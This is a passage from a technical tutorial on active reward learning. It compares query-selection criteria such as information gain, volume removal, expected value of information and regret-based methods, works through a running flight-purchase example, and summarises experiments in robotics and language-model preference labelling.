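For the query about A and C, a user with p = 0 picks C with probability 0.119, and a user with p = 3 picks it with probability 0.731. The assistant therefore expects C with probability 0.425, which gives the answer an entropy of 0.984 bits. If the assistant knew p, the remaining entropy would be 0.527 bits for p = 0 and 0.840 bits for p = 3, or 0.683 bits on average. The difference is 0.300 bits, calculated from the unrounded figures.

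A system that used only the first term would ask about A and its copy, because that is the query whose answer it is least able to predict. But the two flights are equally good, so the user's choice between them is arbitrary, and the second term cancels the whole bit of uncertainty. The second term penalises a question only when a user with a given reward would be unsure of the answer, not whenever the assistant finds the answer hard to predict.

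The gain is the same if the assistant calculates it from its belief about p. That belief starts with an entropy of 1 bit. It falls to 0.585 bits if the user picks C and to 0.785 if the user picks A, which averages to 0.700 after weighting by the probability of each answer. The version based on answers is more convenient when the system has only a sample of M rewards from its posterior. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, estimate it as

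I(Q) ≈ (1/M) Σ_w Σ_r P(w | Q, r) log₂ [ P(w | Q, r) / P̄(w | Q) ]

where P̄(w | Q) is the average probability of answer w over the M sampled rewards. This needs only the answer probabilities that the system already uses for its updates.

The gain also depends on how reliable the user is. The query about A and C yields only 0.093 bits when β = 0.5, but a full bit when the user never errs, because the choice then reveals whether p is 0 or 3. For such a user, the second term is zero as long as no options tie, so the question with the least predictable answer is also the most informative.

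### Building a query one option at a time

A pool of 100 proxies contains about 75 million possible queries of five, too many to score before each question. Mindermann and colleagues build a query greedily instead:

1. Pick one proxy from the pool at random.
2. For every other proxy in the pool, compute the information gain of the query with that proxy added.
3. Add the proxy that gives the highest gain.
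4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the query has K options.

For K = 5, the procedure evaluates 99 candidates for the second place, then 98, 97 and 96, for a total of 390. The number of evaluations grows in proportion to K and to the pool size, while the number of possible subsets grows roughly as the pool size to the power K.

The random start can lead to a poor query when the query is small. Suppose the flight assistant wants a pair of proxies. If it starts with A, adding B gives 0 bits and adding C gives 0.300, so it adds C and gets the best pair. It gets the same pair if it starts with C. But if it starts with B, its best option is to add C, which gives only 0.018 bits. With three proxies, this happens one time in three. In a larger pool, almost any starting proxy is likely to have a useful partner, and a system could also try several starts with little extra computation.

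Requiring a fixed K can also make a query less informative. If the assistant has to expand the pair of A and C to three options, it must add B, and the gain drops from 0.300 to 0.018 because nearly every user then picks B. The assistant would do better to stop adding options once the gain falls.

Bıyık and colleagues proved a guarantee for another greedy method, which chooses each query for its immediate information gain without planning later ones. If the set of possible queries is finite and the calculations are exact, the greedy sequence yields at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best sequence's information using log(1/ε) times as many queries. Reaching 90% would take at most 2.3 times as many. The proof relies on an extra query never reducing the total information, but an extra option within a query can reduce it, as B does, so the guarantee doesn't extend to building a single query option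 by option.

### Volume removal and its failure

In robotics, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had used a different criterion in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They chose pairs of driving trajectories whose comparison they expected to remove the most volume from the space of possible rewards. An answer lowers the weight of every reward that made it improbable, and the volume removed is the total weight lost before the system rescales the weights. They generated the trajectories by continuous optimisation rather than taking them from an existing set. In simulated driving, the method approached the right reward faster than methods that chose questions passively or only from existing trajectories.

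In the formulation that Bıyık and colleagues analyse, the expected volume removed by a query is

1 − Σ_w P̄(w | Q)²

The volume removal score depends only on the predicted answer, like the first term of the information gain, and it is highest when all answers are equally probable. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query with K identical options always reaches the maximum, 1 − 1/K. For the flights, volume removal gives the query about A and its copy a score of 0.500, just above the 0.489 for A and C. It also gives 0.035 to the query about A and B, whose answer carries no information about p.

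Volume removal had nevertheless worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation. A search through continuous trajectories usually stops at a local optimum, which may be informative, before reaching the global optimum, which is useless. A search of a proxy pool is more likely to find the global optimum, because a program can score every pair of proxies. Many pairs also lead to identical behaviour. If the flight pool contains random penalties between 0 and 9, two proxies select the same flight about half the time, and an exhaustive search by volume removal would choose one of those pairs.

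Even with exact duplicates removed, volume removal can choose questions that users can't answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that is learning how fast to move and starts with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Volume removal makes it ask the user to compare 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which would split the possibilities in half if the user answered perfectly, but no real user can tell these speeds apart. Information gain takes this into account, provided that the answer model describes how often people confuse similar options.

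### What happened with real people

Sadigh's group tested volume removal in simulation and on people. In the human study, described in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), each participant answered ten questions about driving. The participants' true rewards were unknown, so they used a seven-point scale to rate driving based on the learned weights and on slightly and heavily altered weights. They preferred the learned version, but most had very similar learned weights, so the study doesn't show that the questions adapted the car to individual tastes. Sadigh attributes this to the limited features and simulator.

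Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria, first with simulated users in four tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. For each task they generated 500,000 possible pairs of trajectories and 100 random true rewards. Information gain aligned the learned weights with the true ones faster in all four tasks. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions, but only slightly fewer than with random questions.

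They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. After every question, participants rated how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

- In all three tasks, participants found the information-gain questions easier (p < 0.005).
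- Volume removal produced more pairs that participants could not tell apart, and the difference was significant in driving and tossing.
- In those two tasks, participants also preferred the final behaviour learned through information gain (p < 0.05).

The last result matters most, because easy questions are of little use if they lead to the wrong behaviour. But the study was small and didn't test random questions, so it shows an advantage over volume removal rather than the full value of choosing questions actively. The researchers also asked participants to rank the features at the start to make their answers more consistent, which probably made the task easier than it would be for an ordinary user.

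Because even easy questions take time, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty, measured in bits, from the information gain of each query, and stop when the result is negative for every query. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 bits for each question to the flight buyer. The assistant first asks about A and C, with an expected gain of 0.300 bits. If the user picks C, asking again would bring an expected 0.142 bits, which still exceeds the penalty. After a second C, the probability of p = 3 is 97% and a third question would bring only 0.030 bits, so the assistant stops. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, at this point, no list of further questions fixed in advance would bring enough information on average to offset its total penalty. The designer must decide how many bits to subtract for a minute of the user's time. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set this value from the results of 100 simulated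 users.

### The experiments on active inverse reward design

Mindermann and colleagues tested information gain on queries about proxy rewards in two simulated domains. In flight shopping, the system chooses once among 100 flights, each described by 20 numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. In "Chilly World", a robot moves around a 10-by-10 grid for 20 steps, avoiding random walls. The features are the robot's distances from 20 objects on the grid. The true reward gives each object a temperature, and the robot should approach hot objects and keep away from cold ones. The objects are in different places in each test environment, so a robot that has learned about only the nearest few may do badly.

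Unless stated otherwise, the system started with a uniform prior over a million possible true rewards and took its discrete queries from a pool of 100 proxies. It made 20 queries in one training environment. After each answer, it computed the average reward under its posterior and used it to plan in 100 test environments with the same true reward. The researchers recorded the regret in those environments and the entropy of the posterior.

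A program, rather than real users, supplied the answers by drawing them from the answer model with β = 0.5. The system assumed the same β when it updated its belief, so its model of the user was exactly right, which is the most favourable case. How often the simulated user errs depends on the size of the rewards as well as on β. With 20 weights drawn between −9 and 9, the values of two random flights typically differ by tens of units, and the simulated user picks the worse one only about 3% of the time, compared with 27% for the flight buyer in the running example choosing between A and C.

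**Query size.** Small random queries overtook full inverse reward design within about five questions. The test used 10,000 possible true rewards, any of which could serve as the proxy. The researchers repeated full inverse reward design 20 times for comparison, although a designer would normally do it once. They suggest starting with large queries, which do better at first, then switching to smaller ones, but they did not test this.

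The next experiment compared greedy selection with random queries, the best of 10,000 random queries, and full inverse reward design, using five options per query. Greedy selection led to much lower test regret than random queries or full inverse reward design. Its advantage over random queries grew with time, probably because a random query rarely addresses the little uncertainty left near the end. It did as well as the best of 10,000 random queries with about 4% as many evaluations.

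That search covers a tiny part of the 75 million possible queries, so the comparison doesn't show that greedy queries are close to the best possible. It is still a demanding standard, because the best of 10,000 random draws should rank in about the top 0.01% of all queries.

In a feature query, the user sets some weights and the query fixes the rest. The system must choose which weights to leave free and what values to give the others. It picks the free weights greedily and adjusts the fixed ones by gradient descent, repeatedly changing them in the direction that raises the information gain. This search often got stuck at poor local solutions until the researchers added a small random search for a starting point.

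They compared three versions with one free weight:

| Version | Free weight | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random | chosen at random | all 0 |
| Partly active | chosen by information gain | all 0 |
| Fully active | chosen by information gain | optimised |

The fully active version did best, but choosing only the free weight already gave good results and took less computation.

The flight example shows how much the fixed weights can matter. Suppose the red-eye weight is free, with nine evenly spaced settings between −9 and 9, and the price weight is fixed at −1. With a stop weight of 0, four of the nine settings select C and five select A, making the query worth 0.285 bits. With a stop weight of −5, two settings select C and seven select B, making it worth only 0.005 bits. Zero works well here, but another pool of flights could need a different value.

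**Linear questions about quadratic rewards.** In the most ambitious test, the true reward was quadratic, with terms for pairs of features as well as single ones. The queries contained only linear rewards, which are easier for people to understand. Feature queries with one free weight still reduced test regret, and they did better than random feature queries and repeated full inverse reward design.

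The researchers also ran a version that wrongly assumed the true reward was linear. Its belief reached a low entropy, but its test regret stayed high. Entropy measures only how undecided the system is among the rewards on its list. If none of them is right, the one that best fits the answers can still end up with nearly all the probability.

A flight buyer might mind stops only on overnight flights, where each stop is as bad as paying $5 more, and not mind the red-eye itself. For this user, A is worth −11 and C is worth −8, so the user picks C 95% of the time. The assistant assumes that a stop always costs $5 and considers only p = 0 and p = 3, so it treats each choice of C as evidence for p = 3. After five choices of C in a row, it is more than 99.9% sure that p = 3. It would then buy a nonstop daytime flight for $10 rather than one with a stop for $8, and the user would pay $2 extra to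 avoid a stop they don't mind. More questions about A and C would only make the assistant more confident.

The system can't detect this problem from information gain, which is also computed only over the rewards on the list. The researchers could see the problem in the 2018 experiments because they knew the true reward and could measure regret.

The last comparison added up the test regret after every query, which favours methods that learn early. The true rewards were again nonlinear and the proxies linear. Larger discrete queries had much lower totals than small ones, but the simulated user answered both equally accurately. Feature queries worked well even when the user set just one weight.

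Together, these experiments are good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold. They don't show how accurately people answer either type of query, and Mindermann and colleagues named user studies as a next step.

### Pointing the questions at what is missing

Information gain is calculated from the robot's current belief, so if poor demonstrations have made the robot confident about something false, questions about it will seem uninformative. Merker and colleagues addressed this problem in *Asking Smarter Questions*. As described earlier, their robot first identifies the features that a person's demonstrations taught badly and makes its prior flat on those. It then chooses questions by ordinary information gain. Because most of the remaining uncertainty concerns these features, the questions focus on them.

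They tested the method on two simulated tasks in which an arm with seven joints carries a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. After ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, the robot took its pairs from a bank of 50,000 trajectories. Over 20 such cases, the new prior led to an average of 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one case with two neglected features.

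One alternative kept the misleading prior but chose questions only for what the answers would reveal about the neglected features. It learned more slowly than the method with the corrected prior. This makes sense, because even the answers to well-chosen questions first have to correct the false belief.

The robot can also explain which feature a question is about, for instance by asking the person to concentrate on how close the cup comes to them. The answer model then assumes that the person ignores all other features. In a study with 12 people, Merker and colleagues tested the old and new priors, each with and without explanations. Participants answered ten questions for each of two tasks in each of these four conditions. The new prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly (p < 0.001), and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.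 Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not significantly prefer having them.

The design favoured the method in two ways. Participants answered according to a reward the researchers had given them rather than their own wishes. The robot also received the correct list of neglected features, which it would normally have to infer. In simulation, mistakes in that list gave the robot a worse starting point.

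Explanations had a drawback in simulation too. When only one feature was missing, the robot's performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The robot kept learning about the neglected feature but learned nothing about how to weigh it against the others. One participant also wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the feature. Similarly, if the assistant asked the flight buyer to consider only whether a flight is overnight, the buyer would always choose C over A. The assistant would learn that red-eyes are bad but not whether avoiding one is worth $2.

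### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale. They train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, and they can usually generate far more pairs than people can judge. According to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), common ways of scoring candidate pairs include expected information gain, the entropy of the predicted answer, and the variance of the predicted difference in reward.

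*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares eight rules for choosing which pairs of responses to label. The experiments used two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The training set had 40,000 prompts with ten responses each. In every round, the program drew 500 prompts, which gave 22,500 possible pairs of responses to the same prompt. Each rule selected between 125 and 1,000 of these pairs for labelling, and the program then retrained the reward model.

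Their preferred rule, called D-optimality, comes from the classical theory of experiments. It treats the inputs to the network's final layer as features and selects the batch with the largest value of

det Σ (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ p(1 − p)

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the features of the two responses in a pair, p is the predicted probability that the first one wins, and the sum runs over the pairs in the batch. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the answer is almost certain. The determinant is large when the pairs differ from each other in many directions, so it discourages near-repetitions within a batch. A rule that scored each pair separately might select flights A and C as one pair and D and E as another, although the flights in each pair differ by the same $2 and overnight leg.

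A version of D-optimality that also includes the pairs already labelled is closely related to information gain. If the posterior is Gaussian, its entropy depends on the determinant of its covariance, and maximising the determinant above approximately minimises that entropy. Unlike the entropy of the predicted answer, D-optimality assigns no value to a pair of identical responses, because φ₁ − φ₂ is zero.

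Both versions of D-optimality gave better and more stable results than the other rules. Shen and colleagues measured how well each reward model ranked 500 responses to every test prompt and how good its top choice was, over five runs. Both versions beat BatchBALD, which uses a Bayesian neural network to estimate information gain for a whole batch. A cruder approximation on the last layer thus worked better than a more direct estimate that depends on a full belief about the network. Smaller batches also helped, because the program could use each set of answers before choosing the next questions. The labels came from existing reward models rather than people, so this study also provides little evidence about whether people can easily judge the selected pairs.

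The benefit of active selection may be smaller in other settings. In robot experiments that used information gain with neural networks, Zhou and Biyik found only a slight and uncertain advantage over random comparisons. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares an active rule with random selection, at equal budgets, for language models that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The candidate responses come from the model in training, and as the title indicates, random selection is hard to outperform. A selection rule can help little if nearly every pair in the pool is already relevant and reasonably informative.

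*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger savings, matching or beating fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. But its two new rules favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. The answers to such pairs are often easy to predict, so they may reveal little about the reward. Melikidze and colleagues favoured these pairs because earlier work had found them to be good examples for training a language model, and they judged their rules mainly by how well the trained models performed.

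## Choosing the question that settles what to do

Information gain counts everything an answer reveals about the reward, whether or not it affects what the system will do. Suppose the flight assistant must buy D or E and is unsure about two penalties. The stop penalty s is 0 or 5, the red-eye penalty p is 0 or 3, and all four combinations are equally likely. The assistant can ask about any two of A, B and C, and β = 1.

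| Query | Information gain about the reward (bits) | Value for choosing between D and E |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.469 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.464 | 0.096 |
| A or C | 0.300 | 0.246 |

The two columns rank the queries in opposite orders. The choice between A and B reveals a lot about s, but D and E are both nonstop, so s makes no difference to which is better. An assistant that chose questions by information gain would first ask about something irrelevant to the purchase.

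### What an answer is worth

The last column is the expected value of information (EVOI), the expected value of the best policy after the answer minus its value before. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) traces the idea to work by Howard in 1966, and *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) uses it to choose questions for recommender systems. In the notation used here,

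EVOI(Q) = Σ_w P̄(w | Q) max_π E[ V_r(π) | w ] − max_π E[ V_r(π) ]

P̄(w | Q) is the predicted probability of answer w, and V_r(π) is the value of policy π in the environment where the system will act. The first average uses the belief after the answer, and the second uses the belief before it.

Suppose again that s is 5 and only p is unknown. Without asking anything, the assistant would buy D, worth −7.5 on average. If it asks about A and C, there are two possible outcomes:

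- The user picks C, with probability 0.425. The assistant switches to E, worth −8.
- The user picks A, with probability 0.575. D's average value rises to −6.70, and the assistant buys D.

The expected value after the answer is −7.254, an improvement of 0.246. If the assistant offers all three flights, only a choice of C changes what it buys. That answer has a predicted probability of 2.5%, and the query is worth only 0.021. Knowing p for certain would be worth 0.5, so no series of questions can be worth more.

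Since the price weight is −1, these values are in dollars. The question about A and C is worth about 25 cents, which the designer can compare directly with the cost of the user's time. Bıyık and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from information gain, which requires someone to convert that cost into bits.

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves that EVOI is never negative, since the system can always ignore the answer. EVOI is zero when no answer would change the policy. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent incurs a penalty each time it queries a reward, and querying the rewards of states it can't avoid isn't worth the penalty.

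The drawback of EVOI is the amount of planning it requires. A policy's average value equals its value under the average reward, so the system has to solve one planning problem for each possible answer. Building one five-option query greedily from 100 proxies involves evaluating 390 candidate queries, with 1,360 possible answers in total. Choosing queries by information gain requires no planning at this stage. The extra work is trivial for a choice of flights, but it could make EVOI impractical for a robot.

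### Looking more than one question ahead

This formula assumes that the next question will be the last. Suppose the assistant asks about A and C and a user with p = 3 picks A, which happens 27% of the time. The probability of p = 3 falls to 0.234. If the assistant repeated the question and the user picked C, the probability would rise only to 0.652, just short of the two-thirds at which the assistant switches to E. Neither answer would change the purchase, so the second question has an EVOI of zero, and an assistant that stops asking when EVOI is zero would buy this user the wrong flight.

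Two choices of C in a row would raise the probability to 92%. The option to ask two more questions is worth 0.103, even though the first is worth nothing alone. The assistant needs the second question only if the user picks C in the first, so it would ask 1.26 questions on average. Asking is worthwhile if each question costs the user less than about 8 cents.

Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, explain that analysts usually look only one step ahead because an exact calculation must consider every possible sequence of observations. Their approximation uses the fact that the total change in log odds from many independent answers roughly follows a normal distribution, so a system can estimate the value of a long run of questions without listing every sequence.

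Tolpin (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, found that the one-step estimate is often far too low when a system uses noisy measurements to pick the best of several items. A less short-sighted estimate led to much better choices in tests with normally distributed values.

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, used a one-step estimate of a question's value for robots that ask questions while they work. The robot interrupts a person only when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Myers et al. acknowledge that the estimate has two errors in opposite directions. It leaves out the benefit of later questions, but it also values the future as if the robot were about to learn exactly what the person wants. They suggest that the errors may partly cancel, which is plausible but not safe to rely on in a new task. In simulated driving,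 their method scored higher than random questioning or a rule based only on uncertainty, and it asked fewer questions.

### Worst-case regret and bound queries

Computing EVOI requires a probability for every possible reward. The system in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) instead keeps a set of rewards that the answers have not ruled out, without assigning them probabilities. A policy's maximum regret is its largest regret under any reward in this set. The system provisionally picks the minimax policy, which has the smallest maximum regret, and that smallest value is called the minimax regret.

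Each question is a bound query, which asks whether the reward for one action in one state is at least b. A yes raises the lower bound on that reward to b, and a no lowers the upper bound to b. People who find such numbers hard to judge can instead choose between a certain outcome and a gamble.

Regan and Boutilier tested two ways to pick the reward to ask about. "Halve largest gap" picks the reward with the widest interval. "Current solution" multiplies each interval's width by how often the action occurs under the minimax policy or the adversary's best policy, whichever is greater, and picks the reward with the largest result. Both then set b at the middle of the interval, so either answer halves it.

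For the flights, the bounds can apply to the penalties. Suppose s and p could each be anything from 0 to 9, and the assistant has to buy D or E without choosing at random. D has a maximum regret of 7, in case p is 9, and E has one of 2, in case p is 0. The assistant provisionally chooses E. The current-solution rule never asks about s, because neither flight has a stop. It proceeds as follows:

| Question | Answer | Remaining range of p | Maximum regret of D | Maximum regret of E |
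|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 to 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Is p at least 4.5? | No | 0 to 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Is p at least 2.25? | Yes | 2.25 to 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

After two questions, E is the better flight for every remaining p, so the assistant stops, even though it has determined p only roughly and has learned nothing about s. In general, the system stops when minimax regret falls below a chosen tolerance. *RIGA* (2023) describes the same rule and notes that a tolerance of zero guarantees the best option.

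Regan and Boutilier ran their method on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each. The current-solution rule brought minimax regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, although the reward intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width. The rule that halves the largest gap cut the width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. With the current-solution rule, the policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the remaining questions served to prove this. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, asking about only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs brought regret almost to zero.

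These guarantees hold only if the user answers without error. Under the answer model with a finite β, no answer rules out any reward. If p could be 0 or 3, the maximum regret would stay at 1 for D and 2 for E however many times the user picked C over A. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) avoids this with a Bayesian version that averages regret over the belief and asks the user to compare the option that currently looks best with its strongest challenger.

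### Maximum-regret selection

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, also choose pairs of behaviours by regret, but they consider only behaviours that are optimal for some possible reward. If π₁ is best for r₁ and π₂ is best for r₂, the score of a query about them is

P(r₁) P(r₂) [ regret of π₁ under r₂ + regret of π₂ under r₁ ]

The score is high when both rewards are probable and each one's best behaviour does badly under the other. It is zero when the two rewards lead to the same behaviour, however different their weights are. If the assistant could ask about D and E directly, the score would be 0.25 × (1 + 2) = 0.75. This calculation uses differences in value, whereas the original method uses ratios, which stop making sense when rewards can be negative.

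In simulation, Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain on three tasks, with 200 runs of ten questions for each. In the simplest, a driving task with four features, both methods produced equally good driving, although information gain found more accurate weights. With more features, maximum regret did better. In the most complex task, where a mobile robot had to respect a user's preferences about 18 areas, maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions, while information gain still had an average error of about 15% after eight.

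The questions were also easier to answer. In the simplest driving task, the simulated user answered correctly 94% of the time, compared with 84% for information gain, because behaviours with a large regret differ clearly in value. Wilde and colleagues did not test the method on people. Lindner and colleagues later got worse results with their own version and could not investigate why, because the original code was not public.

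### Information Directed Reward Learning

A query about two behaviours that might be best is not always possible, and another query may be more informative. The flight assistant can't ask about D and E, but it can ask about A and C. Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), from Lindner and colleagues, separates the policies it wants to compare from the questions it can ask:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior and plan for each to get the candidate policies.
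2. Take the two candidates whose difference in return (total reward) is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer brings the most information about that difference.
4. Update the belief and repeat.
5. At the end, train a policy on the average reward.

For the flights, samples with p = 0 and p = 3 give D and E as candidates. E is worth p − 2 more than D, so the difference is either −2 or 1. If s is also unknown, as in the first table, the question about A and B gives no information about this difference, the one about B and C gives 0.097 bits, and the one about A and C gives 0.300 bits. IDRL therefore selects the question about A and C, as does EVOI.

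Lindner and colleagues considered maximising information about which policy is best, but rejected this because it would require a distribution over all possible policies and could waste questions on deciding between policies of nearly equal value. Maximising information about the difference in return avoids wasting questions this way, because if two policies are certain to have almost the same return, there is little uncertainty about the difference.

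In the main test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated 20 short clips of movement. The table shows the regret of the final policy for two robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant".

| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
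| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Expected improvement searches for clips with the highest ratings. It and the other two alternatives chose clips from all parts of the corridor about equally often. IDRL first chose clips near the start, then clips further along as its policy learned to travel further. IDRL's reward model was more accurate in the places that affected the choice of policy, but not necessarily overall. In smaller environments, its reward errors measured over all states were usually larger than those of the alternatives.

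To achieve this improvement, IDRL took about 40 hours per run, compared with two or three for the alternatives. Updating the candidates only once reduced this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but lost much of the improvement.

Results were mixed on eight standard control tasks, mostly simulated robots learning to move, with neural reward models and 1,400 simulated comparisons. IDRL learned faster than the alternatives on average. It did clearly better on a hopping robot, about the same on a walking robot, and worse than random questions on a running robot. Part of the effect probably came from the pool of questions rather than the selection rule, because IDRL also drew clips from its candidate policies. A version without those clips did better on some tasks and worse on others. The IDRL runs took about 80 hours on a graphics processor, four times as long as the alternatives.

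A more recent method, *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), starts from an upper bound on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. The bound gives more weight to uncertain rewards that the best policy would often collect. Since the best policy is unknown, the method estimates which states and actions that policy might reach. Like the current-solution rule, it directs questions to rewards that matter for behaviour.

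### A guarantee on the final policy

IDRL is designed to find a good policy, but it has no guarantee on how many questions it will need. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) provide such a guarantee for expert demonstrations in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. PAC (probably approximately correct) here means that, under the posterior, the policy's regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

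The system chooses a starting state, and the expert demonstrates from there. For each state, the method compares the action it would currently take with every alternative and puts the possible loss into one of three classes:

- correct, if the alternative is no better
- approximately correct, if it is better by less than ε(1 − γ)
- not correct, if it is better by at least that much

The factor 1 − γ allows for small losses that accumulate over many steps. The method, called PAC-EIG, requests the demonstration with the highest expected information gain about these classes. Once an action is known to be best, learning by how much adds no information about the classes. The same paper presents Reward-EIG, which uses information gain about the reward itself and so would keep requesting demonstrations, even when they would only show how much better the action is.

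The proof has three steps. If no policy meets the PAC condition, there must be some state where the current action has a real chance of being clearly wrong. An expert would act differently in that state depending on whether the action is right or wrong, so a demonstration there brings a minimum amount of information:

δ (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / ( 4 |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S| )

where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. The initial uncertainty about the classes is finite, so dividing it by this minimum gives an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations.

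The limit is extremely loose. With 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In a test with 100 states and two possible starting states, a version of PAC-EIG met the condition with ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 queries. The theorem guarantees that the method will eventually finish, but experiments are a better guide to how long it takes.

That version weights each state by how often the policy visits it, which seems to have made the difference. Plain PAC-EIG did about as well in that test as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, an earlier method that requests demonstrations where the policy's regret could be high. In grids where the agent could start anywhere, seeking information about the reward or about regret led to similar results on both measures, probably because almost every part of the reward mattered for some starting state. ActiveVaR roughly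 matched them there too. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues combined their approximate posterior, QVIRL, with Reward-EIG and with ActiveVaR in a simulated moon landing. Both rules did much better than random queries.

PAC-EIG could in principle score proxy queries, since it needs only the probability of each answer. However, its guarantee might not hold for them. The proof assumes that the system can request a demonstration in the state where its policy may be wrong, but a restricted pool of proxy queries may not include one that reveals the mistake.

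### When to stop asking

The PAC condition can also serve as a stopping rule, and it can give a different result from the other rules. Suppose the flight buyer has picked C over A once. The probability of p = 3 is then 86%, and the assistant now plans to buy E.

Asking again has an EVOI of only 0.016, or 1.6 cents. Only a choice of A would change the purchase, and the assistant would then be so close to the threshold that switching to D would gain little. Under the one-step rule, the assistant stops asking if a question costs more than 1.6 cents. But there is still a 14% chance that p is 0 and E is the worse flight by 2, so a designer who accepts at most a 10% chance of losing more than 1 would want another question. A second choice of C would cut the risk to 2.6%.

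EVOI weighs the average benefit of a question against the cost of asking it, whereas the PAC rule limits the chance of a large mistake whatever the cost. The value of perfect information is a third way to decide when to stop. After two choices of C, knowing p for certain would be worth 5.2 cents. If every question costs more than that, the assistant can safely stop, because no sequence of questions could be worth more than the cost of its first question.

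Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, tested a rule for when to stop asking a person questions about several alternatives. The user says how many times better one alternative is than another. For each rival to the current leader, the system calculates the posterior probability that the rival is better by more than a tolerance. It stops when these probabilities sum to at most 10%. Several rivals may beat the leader at once, so the sum can overstate the risk, which makes the rule more cautious. The rule remains valid when earlier answers determine later questions, because the posterior depends only on the questions and answers.

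In simulations with a 5% tolerance, the stopping rule avoided 11% to 36% of the additional comparisons allowed. The loss exceeded the tolerance in at most 9.5% of the runs it stopped, just within the 10% limit. Such a rule's accuracy depends on the assumed noise, so a designer should check it on realistic answers before relying on it.

### One decision or many

Questions about the policy save effort when the system knows which decisions it will face. If the assistant only ever buys from A, B and C, and knows that s is 5, it should buy B whether p is 0 or 3. So every question has an EVOI of zero, IDRL's candidates are all B, and the assistant buys the right flight without asking anything.

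If the assistant then has to choose between D and E and the user is no longer available, it knows no more about p than it did at the start, and buys D. If it had used information gain, it would have asked about A and C earlier, and a user with p = 3 would have led it to the right flight 73% of the time. Lindner and colleagues designed IDRL for a single environment and say it might not be the best way to learn a reward for use elsewhere.

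More accurate weights don't guarantee better behaviour elsewhere either. When Wilde and colleagues tested driving in five new situations, the error there had a correlation of 0.92 with the error in the training path, but only 0.28 with the error in the weights. However, the new situations differed only in where the other car started. For the mobile robot, whose features described particular areas, neither error predicted performance on new routes.

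The best aim therefore depends on which decisions the system expects to face. Lindner and colleagues suggest learning rewards that lead to good policies over a distribution of environments. EVOI can serve this aim if it is averaged over future decisions. For example, if there is a one-in-ten chance that the assistant will later choose between D and E, asking about A and C is worth about 2.5 cents now, even though the answer can't affect today's purchase.

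Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to a known set of environments. Their system requests demonstrations where they would reveal parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that matter in at least one of those environments. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. Information gain is a reasonable default when designers can't say which environments to expect, because they then have no set of environments to average over. Some of the questions it selects will still turn out to be as irrelevant as comparing A with B was to choosing between D and E.

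## Using the learned reward in new environments

An assistant that knows exactly how much the user minds stops and red-eyes can still buy the wrong flight when the next list of flights differs in some other way. A new environment can introduce a feature that was absent in training or change the probabilities of a familiar action's outcomes.

### What stays hidden in training

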